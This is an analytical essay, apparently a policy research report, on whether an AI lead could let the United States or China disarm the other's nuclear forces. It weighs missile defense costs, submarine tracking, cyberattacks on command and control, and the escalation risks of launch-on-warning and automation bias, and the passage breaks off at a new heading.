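The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) notes that a larger arsenal is one way to offset better tracking, so China could build more launchers. If China added ten mobile launchers and they had time to disperse, an attacker could need 50 to 250 more warheads, compared with about 20 more for ten added silos. But mobile launchers would give China this advantage only if it moved them out in time, with warheads. China stores nearly all its warheads separately, so the United States would also be using satellites to look for the vehicles that carry warheads to the launchers.

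Better tracking of mobile missiles may make silos more attractive to China, because missiles in silos don't need concealment or warning time to disperse. But CSIS calculates that even if China loaded all its new silos, no more than two or three ICBMs in silos would survive an American first strike. To retaliate with the rest, China would have to launch them before the attack arrived. A Chinese military textbook published in 2020 already calls for rapid response and for keeping land-based missiles on high alert, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*.

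## Could a large AI lead combine several advances into a disarming strike?

Neither extra warheads nor better tracking of mobile launchers would be enough for China to disarm the United States. But a country far ahead in AI might make several advances at once and use one to cover the gaps left by another. If it had sunk seven of eight submarines, for example, it could try to shoot down the missiles from the eighth.

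Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s it could become realistic for a country with a large AI lead to combine several advances into a disarming strike. He thinks either the United States or China could gain that lead. Govind Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and earlier made the same case at greater length while blogging as pimpale.

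### Pimpale's argument

Pimpale lists six requirements for disarming a nuclear power. The attacker would have to stop the enemy from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles that survived, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks cost has protected deterrence more than physics has, because a country could in principle meet any one of these requirements, but no country could afford to meet them all on the scale needed.

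He explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralizing it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors will run out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the side building missiles would.

For this to end in a disarming strike, five things have to be true:

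1. One country gains a large AI lead and keeps it for years.
2. AI makes weapons much faster to design and much cheaper to build.
3. With those weapons, the leading country can find or intercept nearly everything that a first strike would otherwise miss.
4. The other country cannot adapt in time.
5. The leading government trusts systems it has never used in war enough to attack, or at least to make a believable threat.

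The argument depends less on finding submarines than this list may suggest. Pimpale would search for them with satellite radar, lidar and underwater drones, but AI would not remove the limits that depth, clouds and endurance place on those tools. He writes in his blog post that missile defense "is what makes the whole scheme viable", because every other part of a first strike will miss something.

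### How missile defense could make up for an imperfect strike

A defense has three chances to stop a ballistic missile. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes for an ICBM, the engines burn brightly and the missile still carries all its warheads. In midcourse, which can last 20 minutes, the warheads coast through space, perhaps surrounded by decoys. When the warheads and decoys reenter the atmosphere, air resistance separates the light decoys from the heavy warheads, but the defense then has less than 30 seconds and can protect only a small area.

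The table shows how many American warheads would get through on average, with about 90 on each surviving submarine.

| Surviving submarines | Warheads fired | Defense stops 50% | Defense stops 90% | Defense stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 45 | 9 | 1 |
| Three | 270 | 135 | 27 | 3 |
| All eight | 720 | 360 | 72 | 7 |

Two capabilities that are each inadequate alone could together achieve what would otherwise take a nearly perfect one. If China had a 90 percent chance of destroying each of eight submarines, an average of 72 warheads would survive. A defense that stopped 90 percent of those would reduce the average to about seven. Without a defense, China would need a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine to get the same result.

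Seven warheads could still destroy several cities, though. And if a single submarine survived and the defense had a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead, there would still be a 60 percent chance that at least one of its 90 warheads got through. For a 95 percent chance of stopping them all, the defense would need a 99.94 percent chance of stopping each one. These figures assume that interceptors fail independently. If they all ran the same software, a decoy that fooled one would probably fool the rest.

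Pimpale does not claim that any defense could stop an intact arsenal. If the president launched the 400 silo missiles on warning, hundreds would rise from three areas within minutes and probably overwhelm the interceptors. So the attacker would still have to destroy most of the silos before their missiles launched.

### How long would an AI lead have to last?

Pimpale put the American AI lead over China at about seven months in 2026. The number is rough because researchers have no agreed way to measure a country's lead, and companies do not release all their best models. He estimates that once a country's lead was large enough, it would need two to five years to build the necessary weapons, and three to five for missile defense alone.

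A seven-month AI lead would be too short to combine several advances into a disarming strike. Suppose the lagging country reaches each level of AI seven months after the leader and only then starts building countermeasures. If these take as long to build as the leader's strike capabilities, the leader would have an advantage for about seven months. The advantage would be shorter if the lagging country started earlier, which it could do with the many countermeasures that do not depend on advanced AI.

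The lead could grow, however. Pimpale expects a flywheel effect, in which a country with better AI uses it to develop the next generation faster, and his argument depends on something like this happening. If one country started seven months ahead and then progressed twice as fast as the other, after three years its lead would equal three years and seven months of the slower country's progress.

He also thinks the gap between companies is small today partly because researchers take secrets with them when they change jobs. He thinks governments could stop such leaks once they treated AI as a matter of national security. This is plausible, but those governments would also have more reason to spy on each other. By his own account, China already copies enough from the United States to offset much of the effect of American export controls on chips. A country could therefore keep a lead in computing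 power for longer than a lead in ideas.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on how fast the leader turns AI into a military advantage and how fast the other side adapts. If AI improved from below human ability to far above it within months, other countries might not respond in time. He and his coauthor Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think governments should take this possibility seriously even if it is unlikely.

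### How much faster could AI make weapons?

AI already speeds up software development. Pimpale writes that in tests by the research organization METR, the models of 2026 could complete tasks of about an hour with 80 percent reliability, and that models have started to become too capable for the test to measure. He describes them as strong at coding and mathematics but poor at interpreting images and reasoning about physical objects. He expects companies to fix these weaknesses by training the models on more engineering data.

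Even perfect AI engineers would have to wait for weapons to be built and tested. Suppose a weapon takes ten years, four for design and six for construction and testing. If AI made design ten times faster, the program would still take 6.4 years. If design took no time, the program would still take six. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the part of a job you cannot speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go.

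Some tests have a minimum length. An underwater drone that must follow a submarine through a 77-day patrol needs at least 77 days for one full trial, and its designers may have to start again if it breaks down on day 70. They could test many drones at once and simulate some of the conditions, but they would also want trials against submarines as quiet as the American ones, which China does not have.

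Manufacturing may be an even bigger obstacle. Pimpale calls mass production the largest technical uncertainty in his missile defense plan, because much of the knowledge needed to build things reliably is know-how that workers gain through experience. AI could help engineers find faults on a production line, but they would still need to install machines, train people and fix early failures.

### Could AI make weapons ten times cheaper?

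Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by roughly a factor of ten. As evidence, he uses the accounts of the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, about 21 or 22 percent on sales and administration, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on making their products and providing launches.

If AI did all the research and administration for free and nothing else changed, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To cut costs tenfold, they would also have to reduce the cost of production and launches by 68 to 80 percent.

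Pimpale reasonably replies that much of a component's price covers the supplier's design and testing. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Military products also require extensive paperwork and workers with security clearances. AI might remove many of these costs, and mass production would spread the rest over more units.

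The saving would be smaller for anything that requires a lot of concrete. Pimpale thinks AI could help reduce the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to $3 million, but each interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for labor and materials. The total would therefore fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than a factor of four. He suggests that several interceptors could share a silo or launcher, which would lower the cost of each further.

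He also assumes that the other country's costs stay the same, which is hard to accept. A country one or two years behind in the 2030s would still have much better AI than anyone has today. If AI made both sides' weapons ten times cheaper, an interceptor would cost $1 million and a missile $100,000, and the ratio would still be ten to one. To reverse that ratio, AI would have to help the side building interceptors at least ten times as much as the side building missiles.

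### Where does missile defense stand?

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles. Each has about a 55 percent chance of destroying a warhead, according to Pimpale. All 44 would stop about 24 of the 90 warheads on one American submarine if each were aimed at a different warhead. If operators fired four at each target to be surer of hitting it, they would stop ten or 11.

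China is further behind on missile defense. Pimpale writes that China has no publicly known nationwide system, while Russia's protects only Moscow. To protect its cities from American retaliation, China would have to build in about a decade what the United States has been trying to build, without success, since the 1960s.

The United States is trying to do better with Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025 to defend against every kind of missile attack. Its most ambitious part would put interceptors in orbit to hit missiles during the boost phase. No country has such weapons. The United States planned a similar system, Brilliant Pebbles, in the late 1980s but canceled it in 1993.

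Pimpale estimates that with AI, a country could put 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) made a very different estimate in May 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The satellites in CBO's estimate would last only about five years because they would orbit low enough for thin air to slow them down. The table also applies that lifetime to Pimpale's interceptors.

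| | Pimpale, with AI | CBO, without an AI breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the constellation | 100,000 interceptors | 7,800 satellites |
| Missiles it could engage | 10 from one place | 10 launched almost together |
| Price of each | $200,000, including launch | $22 million |
| First set | $20 billion | About $172 billion |
| Twenty years, with replacements | About $80 billion | About $720 billion |

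CBO's price per satellite is 110 times Pimpale's price per interceptor. If AI made the satellites ten times cheaper, 100,000 of them would still cost $220 billion. But CBO thinks 7,800 would be enough, and at the lower price the first set would cost about $17 billion, which China could easily afford. CBO's estimate therefore does not rule out a cheap system, but such a system depends heavily on a price cut that no manufacturer has achieved.

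Pimpale's total also assumes that each interceptor will weigh about a tonne and that reusable rockets such as SpaceX's Starship will cut launch costs to $100 per kilogram. At the roughly $1,600 per kilogram he gives for today's Falcon 9, launching 100,000 interceptors would cost $160 billion instead of $10 billion. If each rocket carried 100 tonnes, the first set would take 1,000 launches and replacements would take another 200 a year. Albon (2025) reports in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* that the interceptors account for most of the cost, so cheaper launches alone would not be enough.

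An American submarine carries up to 20 missiles, twice as many as either constellation could engage at once. Only interceptors passing nearby could reach them. More interceptors would arrive overhead during the several minutes the submarine needed to fire all its missiles, but the defense would still need more than 7,800 satellites to be confident of stopping them all. A defense with enough satellites for one submarine would not need many more for a second one far away, because different satellites would be overhead there.

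### What has Golden Dome achieved so far?

The program's head, General Michael Guetlein, described a more modest plan in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). He wants to connect existing systems by 2028 to defend against a small attack by a country such as North Korea, or a surprise strike on American leaders. A second stage, with new technology such as lasers, is due by 2035. He puts the cost at $185 billion. CBO estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for everything Trump ordered, but Guetlein says CBO is pricing a different system.

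Even the $1.2 trillion system could not fully stop a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to the CBO report quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*.

Twelve companies are competing to build the space-based interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027. In August Guetlein said all 12 had passed the first round of ground tests. But in November the Pentagon cut five from parts of the competition because of poor results in that round, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. SpaceX lost its place in the software contest but is still competing to build hardware. Firefly Aerospace, one of the companies Pimpale uses to show how AI could cut costs, lost its place in the hardware contest.

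Guetlein has told Congress he does not know whether the interceptors can be affordable in large numbers. "If we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production," he said, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*. He mentioned midcourse interceptors as a possible alternative.

The program may also run out of money. In November 2026 it was still using the previous fiscal year's funds, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Trump has asked for about $18 billion more, but the Senate majority leader indicated that Congress was unlikely to provide it in the way he proposed. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports Guetlein's warning that the effort would probably end without this money. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027,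 have questioned the cost and the need for the interceptors, according to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*.

If the first stage works, it could make American retaliation more secure by helping to protect the people who can order it. Golden Dome's difficulties also suggest what China would face in building a similar defense. The United States started with a large space industry and a lead in AI, and it still expects the project to take ten years.

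### Could the defender adapt in time?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence, a case they made in a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and expanded on in the interview. A first strike has to succeed against submarines, silos and launchers at almost the same moment, while the defender only has to save part of one force. The defender also doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's, because many countermeasures are simple.

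Decoys can multiply the number of interceptors a defense needs. Suppose 90 warheads survive and a midcourse defense fires four interceptors at each, with a 55 percent chance of success per interceptor. The defense would need 360 interceptors, and about four warheads would still get through. If each warhead traveled with nine decoys that looked just like it, the defense would need 3,600 interceptors for the same result.

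AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but it would need reliable data about them. Winter-Levy points out that countries have good reason to hide that data and could alter their missile tests to mislead an enemy's software. Pimpale suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would push a light decoy slightly off course but hardly move a warhead. Software cannot fake that difference in mass, but a country could build heavier decoys and carry fewer on each missile.

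Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who wrote *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), argues in Lalwani's summary that countries could use AI to plan military deception and so offset some of what an enemy gains from better surveillance. A submarine fleet might vary its radio traffic, decoys and departures so that the enemy's software kept finding convincing but false patterns. The attacker would then have to know how much of its own picture was false, and collecting more data would not be enough to tell it, because some of the new data would be false too.

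Geist also argues that parts of the problem may be computationally intractable, meaning that the number of possibilities grows too fast for even an extremely advanced AI to work through. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. For some tasks, an attacker might need only an approximate answer rather than the best possible one. But finding seven out of eight submarines would not be enough unless missile defense could intercept the missiles launched by the eighth.

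The United States would probably notice a rival building a missile defense system. Pimpale admits that a buildup of thousands of interceptors in orbit would be highly visible for years. The United States could use that time to send more submarines to sea, build better decoys or prepare to attack the satellites. It could also put more warheads on each missile, though this would not help against interceptors that destroyed the missile before it released them.

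Pimpale replies that a country with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than the other side could invent new ones. That may be true of software, which a country can update in days. But if the answer is another 10,000 satellites, the country with better AI has to build and launch them, while the other side may only need to add decoys to missiles it already has.

A breakthrough in analyzing intelligence would be much harder to notice. Winter-Levy says that if the United States used AI to get more out of data it already collects, its rivals might never find out. The United States might likewise never find out about a Chinese breakthrough. But without missile defenses, China would have to locate every submarine, and if it built those defenses, the United States would see them and start to adapt.

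### Cyberattacks on command and control

China might also try to prevent retaliation by interfering with the computers and communications that American leaders would use to order it. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to affect command and control, and the hardest to assess, because outsiders know little about the networks. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a warning system outright. But he points to Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds weaknesses in software, as a sign that AI could help an attacker cause confusion or delay.

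The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command centers and radio links, which do not all use the same software or frequencies. Some are old enough to rely little on digital technology. An attacker would have to disrupt enough parts at once to stop every valid order from getting through. Meanwhile, American engineers would be using AI to find and repair the weaknesses an attacker would need.

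The attacker would also have trouble testing its plan. A test on the real network could reveal the intrusion, and American officials might mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. Practicing on a copy of the network would be safer, but the copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a secret system. Staying inside the network for years, ready to act, would give the defenders more chances to notice.

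A delayed launch decision would mainly endanger the missiles in silos. If false or missing data held the president up for half an hour, those missiles could be destroyed before anyone ordered their launch. A submarine could still fire the next day, so the attacker would have to keep blocking orders until it had found the submarine.

Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if it detected signs that the leadership was gone. Such arrangements make attacking command and control less useful, but they increase the risk of a launch by mistake.

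### Would leaders trust the plan?

Lalwani asks what would happen if an adviser told the president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to decide whether to believe the claim and then whether to risk the country on it. Xi Jinping or his successor would face the same choice. No rehearsal could show that a disarming strike would work against every submarine, silo and command post at once.

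AI could make this problem worse. If the same AI helped design the sensors, the interceptors and the simulations used to test them, one mistaken assumption could affect all three. The simulations would then show the plan succeeding, because they shared the mistake that would make it fail in reality.

Past leaders have not acted on this kind of advantage. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did and never used them to disarm it. Pimpale describes a secret 1983 study which found that, under generous assumptions, the United States might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The Navy could also track many Soviet submarines at the time, but the United States still did not attack.

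Pimpale thinks leaders might be more willing to attack in the future because more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. He estimates that an attack might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. This could weaken moral objections in the attacker's government, but it would not reduce the retaliation if the attack failed.

Supporters of damage limitation raise a more serious objection to the claim that a disarming strike must be nearly perfect. They see losing two cities as terrible but very different from losing 20. A leader who agreed, and who believed the enemy was about to attack anyway, might accept a strike that left the enemy a few warheads. Winter-Levy acknowledges that technology does not determine how much damage a government would find unacceptable.

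The leading country might also try to win without attacking. It could build its satellites and interceptors openly, then demand concessions from a rival that no longer trusted its own deterrent. Pimpale thinks the leading country could "credibly threaten to win just about any war". The threatened attack would not need to be certain to work, as long as the rival feared that it might.

Winter-Levy replies that bargaining between nuclear powers depends more on resolve than on strength. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, yet they have struggled to change its behavior on the issues it cares about most. He also cites the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan. These examples show that wealth and technology do not guarantee political control, but they are less relevant to Pimpale's scenario, because North Korea still has its nuclear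 weapons and neither the North Vietnamese nor the Taliban faced a credible threat of nuclear attack.

The plan works only if all five conditions hold. If they were independent and each had an even chance, the probability would be about 3 percent. But they are not independent, because a country with an enormous AI lead would be more likely to build cheap weapons, stay ahead of countermeasures and trust the results. The combined probability is therefore higher than multiplying the five separate probabilities would give, and it depends most on whether such a lead ever appears.

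### What if China had the lead?

China would have to overtake the United States before it could build a lead of several years. Pimpale is unsure who will be ahead in the 2030s. He thinks China's chances improve if advanced AI takes longer to arrive, because China has more industrial capacity to make chips and power data centers.

That capacity could also help China turn an AI lead into weapons. If factories limit progress more than design does, China might build interceptors and drones faster than the United States could with equally good AI. But it would need rockets to match. Pimpale bases his launch costs on SpaceX's Falcon 9 and Starship, and China could not count on buying launches from an American company to deploy such weapons.

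China's smaller arsenal would be a bigger handicap, because China has too few warheads for a full attack on the American silos. AI might help it design better missiles, but China would still have to manufacture more warheads. If many silos survived, its missile defense would have to stop their missiles as well as those from a few surviving submarines. CBO's design uses about 780 satellites for each missile it engages. If the number of satellites grew in proportion to the number of missiles, stopping 100 missiles launched together would take about 78,000 satellites.

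Distance would make it harder for China to follow the submarines. The American base in Washington State is about 9,000 kilometers from Shanghai. An underwater drone traveling at 10 kilometers an hour would take about 38 days to get there, using roughly half of the 18,500-kilometer range that China's largest designs are said to have. If it did not return home, it would have about 40 days left to find and follow a submarine. The base in Georgia is even farther away, on the Atlantic.

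Interceptors in orbit would not have this problem, because they pass over the Atlantic as well as the Pacific. China therefore has even more reason than the United States to rely on missile defense in such a plan, although it has less of it today.

China would also have to consider America's allies. NATO's treaty commits Britain and France to treat an attack on the United States as an attack on themselves, though Pimpale thinks it is very unclear whether they would retaliate against China. China would have to either find the British submarine on patrol or guess what orders the prime minister had left in the letter on board.

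## Would these changes make nuclear war more likely even if deterrence holds?

Two countries that could each devastate the other may still fight a nuclear war that neither wanted. Leaders might believe a false alarm or mistake a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. They might also attack because they expected that they would later lose their ability to retaliate. China's buildup and AI-enabled sensing could raise or lower these risks without giving either country the ability to disarm the other in a first strike.

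Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who now teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, uses "strategic stability" to mean a situation in which countries feel no pressure to start or escalate a war unless they have deliberately chosen to (*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, 2026).

A simple calculation shows where the pressure comes from. Suppose a leader thinks the enemy will attack with probability p. If the leader waits and the attack comes, the country suffers damage W. If the leader strikes first, some of the enemy's weapons are gone and the rest do damage F. Striking first then means less expected damage only if:

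p > F / W

When the enemy's weapons are well hidden, a first strike barely reduces the retaliation. Suppose a leader expects 95 units of damage after striking first, 100 after waiting and being attacked, and none if no attack comes. Striking first would reduce the expected damage only if the leader were more than 95 percent sure that an attack was coming. If better sensors cut the damage from retaliation to 50 units, that threshold would fall to 50 percent. The war would still be a catastrophe, so better tracking can make a first strike more tempting long before it makes one safe. The enemy can also do this calculation, and each side's fear gives the other more reason to expect an attack.

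### How fear of losing weapons shortens decisions

A government that fears for its weapons can put them on higher alert, disperse them or prepare to launch on warning. These measures help against a real attack, but they also create dangers. Crews are more likely to have an accident with an armed missile on a road than with a warhead in a depot. The enemy may see launchers leaving their garrisons, conclude that an attack is coming and raise its own alert. Launch on warning leaves leaders only minutes to find out whether an alarm is real.

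Those minutes can be estimated for China from the Pentagon's latest figures, which Erickson (2025) summarizes. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of its launch, and a command center can receive the alert within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm it. The table assumes four minutes for the alert and eight for everything after it except the decision itself. The eight minutes are a guess, and would have to cover checking the radar, reaching Xi Jinping and getting his order to the crews.

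| | ICBM from the United States | Submarine missile from 4,000 km away |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Time left when the alert arrives | 26 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time left for Xi to decide | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |

In 1983 the Soviet warning system falsely showed an incoming American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. That system did not use machine learning, but Horowitz thinks AI could make such an error harder to catch. Engineers would have to train the software on simulated attacks because there have been no real ones, and an enemy might feed it false data. A government that trusted the software might also keep fewer officers like Petrov on watch.

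An alarm is more convincing in a crisis, even if the equipment works as it did before. Suppose a system never misses a real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000.

| Chance of an attack that day, as leaders saw it beforehand | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

Leaders who receive a warning of nuclear attack in calm times should assume that the equipment has failed, but in a severe crisis they would have good reason to believe the same warning. The chance of a false alarm during a 30-day crisis would be about 3 percent.

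Checking warnings against a second sensor can greatly reduce the risk of a false alarm. If satellites and radars each gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on the same day about once in a million days. But if the same AI software interpreted both sets of data, a single mistake could cause both alarms.

AI could also give leaders more time. Horowitz points out that software might recognize a launch faster than people do. If the alert took two minutes instead of four, Xi would have four minutes instead of two to decide how to respond to a submarine attack, which is still very little time.

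### Is China moving to launch on warning?

The Pentagon thinks China is moving toward launching its missiles on warning of an attack, which it calls by the Chinese term "early warning counterstrike". It expects China to keep refining and practicing this for the rest of the decade, according to a passage quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. It also believes that more than 100 of the new silos hold missiles, and that these are "very likely intended to support" such a counterstrike, Breaking Defense (2025) reports.

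China has been adding the necessary sensors. Kristensen and colleagues report that China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025, and that its Rocket Force holds exercises in which it receives warning of a nuclear strike and practices launching in response. In a November 2021 drill, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes, and the commander ordered his troops to launch from where they were instead of evacuating, which was the standard procedure.

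Kristensen and colleagues do not think this proves that China has formally changed its posture. It is unclear from the account of the 2021 drill whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear. For decades China has had silo-based and mobile missiles that it would arm in a crisis and try to launch before an enemy destroyed them. The newer drills may prepare crews to disperse and fire quickly without committing China to fire on a warning alone. Early-warning satellites and radars would also be useful for a future missile defense.

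China's own description of its nuclear alert level has hardly changed. In a report to a nuclear nonproliferation conference in April 2026, the government said its forces keep a "moderate" level of alert in normal times and that the Central Military Commission raises it when the country is under nuclear threat. Kristensen and colleagues expect a nuclear attack on China to follow a period of tension, which would give crews time to fit warheads to missiles.

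Both readings may be right, and China may be acquiring the ability to launch on warning while putting off the decision on whether to use it. As long as nearly all of its warheads are in storage, a false alarm in peacetime could not lead to a large Chinese launch. The danger would start when crews armed the missiles, probably in a crisis, when a false alarm is most believable. China could then break its no-first-use pledge by accident, while its leaders believed they were retaliating.

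### When a conventional attack hits nuclear forces

Some sources say crews can quickly switch a DF-26 regional missile between nuclear and conventional warheads, possibly even after loading it onto its launch vehicle. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the special equipment and trained staff needed for the nuclear mission make this harder than it sounds. But at least one brigade, at Korla in western China, reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions.

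In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would want to destroy DF-26 missiles because they can hit Guam. If about a third of the 300 launchers have a nuclear role and the Americans can't tell which, ten successful attacks on launchers chosen at random would have a 98 percent chance of destroying at least one nuclear launcher. China would then be losing nuclear forces, and officials in Beijing could not be sure that the Americans had hit them by mistake.

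Kristensen and colleagues warn that the United States might also mistake a conventional DF-26 launch against one of its bases, or even preparations for a launch, for a nuclear attack, and then retaliate or strike first. But the president could wait to see what kind of warhead had landed, since a few regional missiles could not destroy the American submarines at sea.

Sensors and communications create a similar problem. Horowitz notes that some countries may run nuclear and conventional forces through the same command systems. Suppose a Chinese radar both guides air defenses and watches for ballistic missiles. Destroying it would make American pilots safer but would also remove part of China's warning of a nuclear attack. Beijing might conclude that the United States was blinding it before a nuclear strike. A Chinese attack on American satellites could cause the same fear in Washington.

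An American crew might mistake a Chinese missile submarine for an attack submarine and sink it. China has only six missile submarines, so it would lose a sixth of its sea-based warheads. If the United States lost one of its eight missile submarines at sea, it would still have about 630 warheads on the others. Better AI classification of sonar contacts would make misidentification less likely if the crew had time to use it.

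Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how large such losses would have to be before China used a nuclear weapon. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon thinks China might also use them in response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear command system, or one with effects similar to a nuclear strike.

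The vagueness may help deter the United States from attacking anything close to Chinese nuclear forces. It also means American officers could cross China's threshold for nuclear use without knowing it. Kristensen and colleagues think that threshold is probably high, because China would rarely gain from using nuclear weapons first.

### When leaders trust an AI estimate too much

People tend to rely on automated advice even when they have better evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz cites an experiment in which people monitored a system, some of them with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed events it failed to point out and followed its wrong advice even when instruments that were always right contradicted it. During the Iraq war in 2003, misplaced trust in the system for distinguishing friend from foe led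 American Patriot missile crews to fire on friendly aircraft.

A slightly exaggerated estimate could matter a great deal in a nuclear decision, and a leader could not check it properly without starting the war. Suppose Xi relies on an AI system's estimate that China has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of eight American submarines, when the real figure is 90 percent. He would expect about an 8 percent chance that at least one submarine survived to retaliate, but the real chance would be 57 percent.

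Estimates of China's ability to find submarines can also do harm in Washington. Horowitz stresses that governments act on what they believe about technology, whether or not it is true. If American officials accepted the claim that Chinese AI leaves a submarine only a 5 percent chance of escape, they might rely more on launching silo missiles on warning. That would increase the risk of war even if the submarines were as well hidden as ever.

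Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to pass through three stages. At first people trust it too much. After some failures they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their trust comes to match how well it works. He considers the first stage the most dangerous, but in the second, officers might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. His research with Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge and experience of AI are more likely to be overconfident in it, so training should help.

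### Who has reason to take risks with AI?

Horowitz argues that the risk depends mainly on how confident a country is in its second strike. A government that expects its weapons to survive gains little from automating its warning system or launch orders, and it can use slower procedures that keep people in charge. But if a government fears losing its arsenal in the first half hour, it might accept a less reliable system for the sake of speed. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that could be tempted.

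If this argument is right, better American tracking of Chinese launchers would push China toward riskier uses of AI, while a larger or better hidden Chinese force would make those uses less attractive. The United States has less reason than most countries to take such risks as long as it trusts its submarines to survive an attack.

Horowitz suggests that authoritarian leaders could favor automation because they distrust their own soldiers, and a machine would not refuse an order. This could apply to China, where Xi has purged senior officers. But people from the same armed forces and defense industry would have to build and maintain the machine, so a leader who suspects that corrupt officials supplied faulty silo lids may not trust their software either.

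Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test any of this. Russia does not fit his argument well. It has a larger arsenal than the United States, yet it has worked on a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could wait near an enemy's coast, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz links this to Russia's weakness in conventional forces. If that is right, a country with plenty of weapons that would survive an attack can still want risky new ones.

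He also gives reasons to expect caution. Armed forces want their weapons to work, they test them, and they dislike giving up control. The American military has already been slower to adopt AI because it is hard to prove that AI is reliable.

### How a crisis over Taiwan could escalate

Suppose China blockades Taiwan, the United States sends ships and aircraft to break the blockade, and Xi raises the nuclear alert level. Analysts describe six stages, from normal readiness to a formal launch order. At the fourth stage, designated base commanders receive authority to launch as soon as a formal order arrives. Trucks and trains carry warheads from the depots to the missile brigades, and launchers drive out of their garrisons.

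Xi wants to make sure these weapons survive. US satellite images show China dispersing armed missiles, and an American AI system estimates an 80 percent chance that China is preparing to strike. Its developers trained it on Chinese exercises, none of which involved so many real warheads, so the estimate is unreliable. The US president sends more submarines to sea and disperses the bombers. This protects America's ability to retaliate, but to officers in Beijing it looks like preparation for a first strike.

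Then the fighting starts. American missiles destroy several DF-26 launchers, some of which had a nuclear role, and a coastal radar that was part of China's warning network. That night, software in a Chinese command center falsely reports missile launches from the Pacific. Without the radar, the command center can't show that the report is false, and Xi has a few minutes to decide how to respond.

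Nobody in this scenario wanted a nuclear war, and several people could have prevented one. Xi could have kept the warheads in storage longer. American commanders could have left the radar alone and accepted more danger to their pilots. Even at the end, Xi could wait a quarter of an hour to see whether anything exploded. Kristensen and colleagues think even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with some of the launchers it keeps in tunnels across its mountains. If Xi believes that too, he does not need to launch on the warning.

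A war could also turn nuclear without any mistake. The Pentagon assessed in 2024 that China would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat in Taiwan gravely threatened the survival of Communist Party rule.

AI's role in this risk is speculative. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) But Liao expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on machine recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions people must make.

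### Attacking before a rival's AI is ready

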